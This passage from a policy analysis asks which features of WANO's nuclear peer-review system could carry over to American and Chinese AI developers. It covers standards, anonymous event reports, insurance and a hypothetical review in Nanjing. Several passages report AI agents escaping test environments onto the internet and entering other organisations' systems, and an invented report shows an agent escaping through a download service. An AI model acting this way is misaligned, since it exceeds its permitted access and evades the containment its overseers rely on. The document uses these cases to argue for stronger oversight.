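The comparison with FINRA also makes the planned body look stronger than it would be. American law requires most brokerage firms to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies wanted federal oversight for their body too, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They now plan to proceed without that oversight, and nobody has said how the body would enforce its standards. Without legal backing, it would depend on much the same peer pressure as WANO, and it would begin with only three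 members.

Critics have focused on the lack of an outside authority. Bill Gates said in September 2026 that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, made a similar objection. The case of Peach Bottom, which the regulator had to close, supports their view. Meserole raised a different concern, telling Congress that strengthening the channels companies already trust would be faster and more effective than building new institutions. That is reasonable advice for American developers that already belong to the Forum, but Chinese developers have no such channel to strengthen.

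Neither OpenAI's proposal nor the companies' planned authority is modeled on WANO, even though Chinese and American nuclear companies already examine each other's work there. OpenAI's proposal would need a treaty or something close to one. The planned authority could start much sooner, but its three founders are all American, and it would set standards for an industry in which some of the strongest competitors are Chinese.

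## Which features could carry over to AI developers

An AI body could adopt some of WANO's features without the others. It could exchange event reports without sending visiting teams, or write common standards without keeping its findings secret. Each feature depends on conditions in the nuclear industry, and several of these are missing among AI developers, especially between American and Chinese ones. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars who apply nuclear lessons to AI safety rules within one country are fairly optimistic. An exchange between rival countries would be harder.

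### The shared cost of an accident

Nuclear operators help one another because an accident at one plant can ruin the business of companies that had nothing to do with it. Before 2011, Engkvist, WANO's former chief executive, worked for a German-Swedish utility that was about to sign contracts to extend the lives of its German reactors. Germany gave up nuclear power after the Fukushima accident, and the utility's plans "changed overnight", he told World Nuclear News.

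Operators depend on each other's safety in this way for two reasons. The public and governments blame nuclear technology no matter where an accident happens, and other operators gain almost nothing from the accident. For example, a German utility could not take over TEPCO's customers in Tokyo.

In an October 2026 opinion article, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj argues that the largest AI companies, like nuclear operators, are hostages of one another. But he also says that if one company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow. Nuclear operators hardly have this problem, since a careful plant loses little when another cuts corners. AI developers have a reason to cooperate because they fear a shared disaster, but the fear of falling behind discourages them.

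AI developers have not yet suffered from one another's failures as nuclear operators have. In 2026, Anthropic reported four cases in which its models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed testing incidents of their own, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House, promising internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord created no new legal requirements, so it was a mild penalty compared with the loss of a whole national market.

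As a rough calculation, helping a rival pays if *p* × (*L* − *G*) is greater than *C*. Here *p* is how much the help reduces the chance of a serious accident at the rival, *L* is the helper's loss from the accident, *G* is the helper's gain from customers who then leave the rival, and *C* is the cost of helping. The invented figures below all use a *p* of one percentage point.

| Who helps whom | Loss to the helper (*L*) | Gain from the rival's customers (*G*) | Expected benefit of helping |
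|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear operator helps a plant abroad | $10 billion | None | $100 million |
| An American AI developer helps an American rival | $20 billion | $5 billion | $150 million |
| An American AI developer helps a Chinese one, and Washington would blame Chinese models for an accident | $5 billion | $5 billion | None |
| An American AI developer helps a Chinese one, and governments would turn against all advanced AI after a disaster | $100 billion | None | $1 billion |

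Sending a few engineers might cost $1 million, so the decision is easy for a nuclear operator. An AI developer also has to count the value of any secrets its rival learns, which could exceed $150 million. If Washington responded to a Chinese accident by banning Chinese models, American developers might gain as much as they lost, and Chinese developers could make the same calculation about an American accident. The argument for helping is therefore strongest for disasters so severe that no government would treat them as only a foreign company's problem, such as a pandemic engineered with a model's help.

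Developers may also misjudge the risk of an accident. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) describes a young industry prone to overconfidence, in which an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage every company's reputation. Each developer benefits from the others' caution and is tempted to take less care itself. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but the decision of some new reactor companies to stay out of INPO supports it. One of them, Aalo Atomics, told Camacho that it was "too early" to commit fully to INPO's framework.

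### Practitioners as reviewers

Reviewers who run reactors themselves notice things that an auditor would miss, and they take good ideas back to their own plants. In AI, some of those ideas would be a rival's competitive advantage. Engkvist accepts that nuclear operators compete in their markets, but says there is "absolutely no competition" on safety. That is possible because a utility wins few customers by learning how another plant maintains its pumps. An AI engineer who spent two weeks at a rival might learn which training methods had failed there, and save months of work without copying any files.

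The knowledge that American and Chinese developers would share in peer reviews may also have military uses. Export controls might limit what American engineers could explain, and Chinese officials would have reason to worry about what their own engineers revealed.

Competition law is a further obstacle, even among American companies. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that American courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without considering their benefits. For most other agreements, courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. The law also covers trade with foreign nations, so it would still apply to an agreement with a Chinese partner. A review of how a developer responds to emergencies should fall into the more lenient category, but a conversation over dinner about prices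 or release dates might not.

Felstead thinks that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter cooperation. Informal assurances from the federal government would not remove the risk completely, because state attorneys-general and private companies can also sue. He proposes legal safe harbours and official guidance, which would help American developers review one another but would not settle what they may tell a Chinese company.

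An AI review body could use reviewers who pose less of a threat, such as former employees, staff of companies that build products on other developers' models, or aviation investigators, but they would know less about how a leading developer works today. A retired shift manager remains useful to a nuclear review for years because reactors change slowly, but an engineer who left an AI laboratory two years ago has missed several generations of models.

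### What a narrower review could cover

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that auditors could examine a developer's risk assessments, emergency procedures and safety culture, much as IAEA teams do at nuclear sites. To assess safety culture, they would ask how employees think about risk, whether bad news reaches senior managers and how the developer spends its money. None of this requires access to a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone would need to run a copy.

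Three subjects look suitable for a narrower review, though not equally so.

| Subject | What reviewers would examine | What the host could keep closed | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident handling | Alarm records, emergency drills, who has authority to stop a model | Training methods, weights, customers' data | Embarrassment if the findings leak |
| Testing procedures | Who runs the tests, when, on which version of the model, and who can overrule the result | The test questions and detailed scores | A rival trains its model to pass the same tests |
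| Security management | Who can reach the weights, how quickly the company removes a former employee's access | Network plans and unrepaired faults | The findings become a guide for thieves |

Incident handling is the safest place to start, because a rival gains very little from learning, for example, that the night shift could not reach a manager. Reviews of testing procedures are workable if visitors look at how the company runs its tests without examining the test questions. Security management is much harder for American and Chinese developers to share. American developers think foreign intelligence services are likely to try to steal their models, and Chinese developers have the same reason to keep Americans away from their defences. Developers in each country could review one another's security, using a common checklist.

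A narrow review would still miss some causes of accidents. At Davis-Besse, managers put production first and cut spending on engineering for years. Reviewers who looked only at the emergency plan would have missed both. A team reviewing an AI developer should at least ask engineers whether they have ever delayed a release for safety reasons, and what happened to them afterwards.

### Secrecy towards the public and the regulator

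The public can more easily accept WANO's secrecy when a regulator with legal powers also inspects the plant, because somebody outside the industry can then act if the private criticism fails, as happened at Peach Bottom.

American AI developers face no inspector comparable to the NRC. Mascellino reports that President Trump called the September accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves. If their peer reviews were as secret as WANO's, the public would have little to rely on except the companies' word.

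Confidential reviews can also give officials a reason to inspect less. According to Camacho, the NRC's chairman has justified plans to cut inspections by pointing to the nuclear industry's strong safety culture. AI developers could similarly cite peer reviews to argue that a new law was unnecessary, and outsiders couldn't check the reviews.

*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House does not plan to publish its framework for vetting frontier models before release, and that only selected companies know the details. WANO, by contrast, explains its methods publicly and keeps only its findings private. Keeping the methods secret would suit an international exchange badly, because a Chinese developer could not prepare for a standard it had never seen.

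A promise of confidentiality is also harder to trust when governments take a close interest in the subject. The host would know that either government might press its own citizens on a review team to hand over what they had learned. Reviewers of AI developers should therefore write their reports assuming that both governments will eventually read them, which would make the reports safer to share but probably blander.

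A workable compromise would be for the body to keep interviews and observation notes private, since releasing them could end an employee's career. It could still publish the date of each review, the standard it used, and the number of serious findings that the developer had not yet fixed. METR's published criticism of Anthropic suggests that AI reviewers can work without total secrecy.

### Written standards of good practice

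A peer review needs a standard that both the host and the visiting reviewers accept. WANO's Performance Objectives and Criteria are based on decades of experience, which AI developers do not have. Researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe.

They disagree much less about how a careful organisation behaves. An AI standard could include objectives such as these:

- Whoever is on duty can stop a model's test without asking a manager.
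- The company tests the version of the model that it intends to release, and tests it again after further training.
- Before each risky test, someone who did not build the test environment tries to break out of it.
- An engineer who raises a safety concern gets a written answer.

None of these depends on how a model works, so a new model would not make them out of date. Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its models had reached the internet from its evaluation environments, which shows why the third objective would be useful.

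Standards also raise fewer legal problems than visits. Felstead notes that American law allows courts to weigh the benefits and harms of standard-setting by recognised bodies. A published standard gives Chinese and American readers the same information, and a Chinese developer could follow it without joining an organisation. According to Stan, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for both national and international standards in an address to the UN Security Council in September 2026.

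The harder question is who writes the standards. OpenAI has publicly confirmed that it is working with Anthropic and Google on the planned standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* that the body's planners do not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, and that nobody has settled the membership rules. Some people in the industry fear that the body will become a barrier to competitors, especially those who publish their models, as many Chinese developers do. Those Chinese developers would have good reason to distrust a standard that three American competitors had written without them, even if its contents were sensible.

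### Review before first operation

A pre-startup review works because it is obvious when a reactor first becomes dangerous. Before the chain reaction starts, the fuel is only mildly radioactive and the owner can still correct mistakes cheaply. The owner also knows the startup date years ahead, which gives WANO time to find reviewers.

The closest moment in AI seems to be a model's public release, but several of the 2026 incidents happened earlier, while companies were testing their models. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. For models that can act on their own, a better time for a review may be just before the developer first gives them tools, internet access or work inside the company. Outsiders would find it hard to know when that moment had come, because no customer would have seen the model yet.

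Public release still matters, above all for open models. A developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, whereas a company that sells access to a model on its own computers can withdraw it or add safeguards. Pre-release review would therefore be especially valuable at the Chinese developers that publish the weights of their best models.

American developers have begun to allow time for outside testing. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give early versions of their models to a testing centre in the Commerce Department (giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). After a presidential order in June 2026, the law firm Skadden advised companies to consider whether their release schedules should allow the government up to 30 days' access (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026)). A peer review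 could take place during that period, but it would have to be quicker than WANO's, for which a plant starts preparing 18 months ahead.

The reviewers could not agree among themselves to hold a model back. Felstead compares four ways in which developers might pause work on a dangerous model:

| How the pause comes about | Risk under American competition law |
|---|---|
| A developer decides on its own to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
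| Developers sign a contract to pause if any model fails its tests | Considerable, because courts may see an agreement to restrict output |
| Each developer makes a separate contract with the same auditor and pauses when the auditor says so | Still significant, though an independent auditor and objective tests give it a better defence |
| A law requires the pause | None |

WANO leaves the decision to the operator, which fits the safest of the voluntary options. An AI review team could work the same way as long as its members made no promises about their own models. However, a developer could still release its model immediately after reading a list of serious faults.

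The gap between reviews would also have to be much shorter. If a developer releases a major model every four months, eleven of every twelve models would reach the public without a review on a four-year cycle. A peer-review body for AI could review the organisation once a year, go through a short checklist before each major release, and collect a few figures in between, such as how long the company takes to stop a misbehaving agent. The annual review would cover habits and management, which change more slowly than models.

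### Anonymous event reports

Event reports work in the nuclear industry because plants use similar equipment and WANO has criteria for what members must report. AI developers also have enough in common for event reports to work, since they train similar kinds of model, often run them on similar software, and have made similar mistakes in isolating them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a proposal that developers decide in advance which events to report, which would make it harder for a company to decide after an incident that it didn't need to be reported.

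WANO limits its reports to members. An AI exchange could also remove the company's name and publish the lesson. This invented report shows how much it could tell other developers without giving away anything valuable:

> During a security test, an agent used a service for downloading software to reach the open internet. An automatic monitor raised an alarm after six minutes. Nobody answered for two hours, because the alarm went to a team that did not work at weekends. No one had checked the download service since the previous test. The company now tries to break out of the test environment before every test, and sends alarms to staff on duty.

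An AI body could improve on the nuclear model by gathering the lessons of its reviews and publishing them, so that a Chinese developer, or a start-up that belonged to no exchange, could act on them at once. WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) acknowledges that the nuclear industry has not systematically gathered the lessons of pre-startup reviews, and that newcomers outside WANO cannot open its database, though they probably need the lessons most.

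However, anonymity would protect AI companies less than it protects nuclear operators. A report of a failed pump could have come from any of hundreds of reactors, but only a handful of companies could have run an unusual test with a thousand agents, and journalists and lawyers would soon guess which one did. Companies might accept being identified over minor faults and near misses, but would hesitate to report an event that could lead to a lawsuit. Some reports would also be useful to attackers. A working jailbreak should be shared only through a restricted channel until developers have blocked it, and American and Chinese companies have no such channel in common.

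Publishing reports of mistakes would avoid many of the obstacles between China and the United States, because Chinese companies would not have to join an American forum and engineers from the two countries would not have to talk privately. A company lawyer would still need to check what each report disclosed. The bigger risk is that companies would publish only the mistakes that make them look conscientious.

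### A choice of regional office

Chinese plants are spread across all four of WANO's regional centres, so their crews can deal with operators in many countries. Jeff Place of INPO told Camacho that INPO had helped bring a next-generation reactor into operation in China. He probably meant China Huaneng's gas-cooled reactor, whose operator belongs to the Atlanta centre.

Letting members choose their centre is useful when there are many members, as in WANO, and when every centre applies the same standard. The leading AI developers are barely enough for one centre, and most of them are in two countries. Separate American and Chinese centres would probably each review only their own country's developers. If developers could choose freely, some might pick whichever centre was more lenient.

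One office in a third country would make more sense, with staff from both countries and from developers elsewhere, such as France's Mistral. If neither government would accept that, the American and Chinese AI bodies could at least compare their methods. WANO is working with INPO, the IAEA and JANSI, the Japanese industry's safety institute, to decide which of their reviews count as equivalent to its own. The AI bodies could similarly agree on a common checklist and let one observer from the other country attend each review. An observer would see less than a reviewer, but enough to report whether the review was serious.

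### Pressure from insurers, regulators and chief executives

A review needs someone whose opinion the host fears, such as the insurer, the regulator or other chief executives in the American nuclear industry. Safer plants also often earn more, because recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, Place estimates. AI developers get some of the same commercial benefit, because customers dislike agents that delete their files, but they earn much less by preventing someone from building a weapon.

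Insurers seem the least ready to help at present. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that insurers were retreating from AI cover because of possible multibillion-dollar claims, and an insurer that offers no cover cannot raise a developer's premium. Trout's remedy resembles NEIL, the nuclear mutual. He wants the law to require a few leading developers to buy cover for catastrophic risks, preferably from a specialised insurer that they own jointly. He would not let a company meet the requirement with an insurer that covers only itself. Joint owners would pay for one another's accidents, which would give them a direct reason to care how a rival ran its tests.

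Insurance can make companies less careful, because somebody else pays for the damage. Trout accepts this but argues that insurers reduce harm when their monitoring outweighs that effect, and only then. He also expects that insurers of this kind won't appear unless the government intervenes. Even if Congress created one, Chinese developers would be unlikely to buy cover from an American insurer or open their records to it.

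The US government could support domestic reviews. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the director of national intelligence may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. This could make an American body stronger but an international one harder to build, because a Chinese developer seems very unlikely to discuss its weaknesses in an organisation that exists with the permission of the head of American intelligence.

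Pressure from fellow chief executives is the easiest kind to copy within the United States. The six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly on safety standards. Like INPO's president, an independent reviewer could read out each company's grade at those meetings. AI executives are rivals and might enjoy a competitor's bad grade, but none would want to explain their own. All six companies are American (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so Chinese executives would not attend. Published grades would be their main exposure to foreign opinion.

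### A mixed team visits a Chinese developer

In a hypothetical case, a developer in Nanjing plans to publish the weights of a new model that can carry out long tasks by itself. Ten weeks before release, the developer's chief executive asks an international AI body to review only the company's incident handling and testing procedures.

The body assembles a team of nine, led by someone from a non-profit evaluator in Singapore. Six members are engineers: two from American developers, two from other Chinese developers, one from a French developer and one from a South Korean developer. The eighth member is an airline accident investigator who knows nothing about AI but a lot about ignored alarms. The ninth is a senior employee of the host, like the host peer on a WANO team.

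| Time before release | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 weeks | The host and the team leader agree in writing on what is open and what is closed |
| 7 weeks | The reviewers receive procedures, incident records without names, and a list of the tests |
| 5 weeks | The team spends six days on site |
| 4 weeks | The chief executive hears the findings |
| 1 week | Two reviewers check by video whether the company has fixed the serious ones |

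On site, the reviewers can interview engineers, read the alarm records and watch a drill. They cannot see the model weights, the training data, the code, the number of chips or any military work. The host withholds the detailed results of testing models on biological weapons, but shows who ran those tests, when, and who approved the conclusion.

At 2 a.m. the leader starts a drill in which a harmless program imitates an agent trying to contact an outside computer. The monitor raises an alarm within four minutes. The engineer on duty sees it but has no authority to stop the run, and takes three hours to reach a manager. The accident investigator then finds a real incident from March with the same delay. In interviews, two engineers explain that stopping a test wastes expensive computing time and that a colleague got into trouble for a false alarm.

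Another reviewer notices that the company finished its safety tests three weeks before it finished training the model, so nobody has tested the version the public will receive.

The team records two serious areas for improvement. To address the first, the company gives duty engineers authority to stop any test, promises not to punish false alarms, and repeats the drill five times at unannounced hours. To address the second, it has to rerun its tests, which could delay the release. The team explains why the old results are unreliable but does not recommend a release date, because a group of rivals that decided when a competitor could release its model would risk breaking competition law.

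| Who | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The developer's chief executive and board | The full report |
| The international body's permanent staff | The full report, stored without employees' names |
| The reviewers' employers | General lessons, such as how to run the drill |
| Other developers, including non-members | An anonymous account of the two problems |
| The public | The date, the subjects reviewed, and whether serious findings remain open |
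| The American and Chinese governments | Nothing beyond the public summary, unless the law compels someone to hand over more |

This review would probably fail before anyone travelled. The American engineers' employers would ask their lawyers whether advice on testing a powerful model counted as an export. If the answer took 45 days, as it can for reactor safety advice, it would use up most of the ten weeks. Chinese officials might also refuse to let American engineers into the building. The body could still hold a useful review by replacing the two Americans with people from third countries, but it would lose the contact between American and Chinese practitioners that makes WANO unusual.

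Even if everyone got permission, the test results would still be closed to the team. Without them, the team could check whether the company had followed its own procedure for biological risks, but not whether the model was dangerous. The company would be right to withhold the results, because they would reveal a capability with possible military value. A separate evaluator or the company's own government would have to judge the results.

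The last weak point is that the developer may publish its model on schedule without repeating its tests if a competitor releases a better one in the final week. The body could report that a serious finding remained open, but by then anyone could have downloaded the model.

### Which features are likely to transfer

The table sorts WANO's features by how well they would work between American and Chinese developers as of December 2026. Several would work better among developers in one country.

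| Prospect | Feature | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Written standards of good practice | Describing how a careful company behaves, and giving Chinese developers a part in the drafting |
| Likely | Anonymous event reports, in published form | Agreeing in advance what to report, and leaving out details that would help attackers |
| Conditional | Concern about the shared cost of an accident | A disaster that governments would blame on AI in general and not on the other country |
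| Conditional | Practitioners as reviewers | Narrow subjects, and permission from both governments |
| Conditional | Review before first operation | A visit that fits the release schedule, with the decision left to the developer |
| Conditional | Secrecy for interviews and notes | Governments that leave the reviewers alone, and a public summary |
| Conditional | Pressure from fellow chief executives | Meetings or published grades that include both countries' developers |
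| Unlikely | Complete secrecy of findings | A strong regulator on each side, which American developers do not have |
| Unlikely | A choice of regional office | Many more developers, in many more countries |
| Unlikely | Pressure from a common insurer or regulator | An institution with power over companies in both countries |
| Unlikely | A review of the whole company by foreign rivals | Methods with little commercial or military value |
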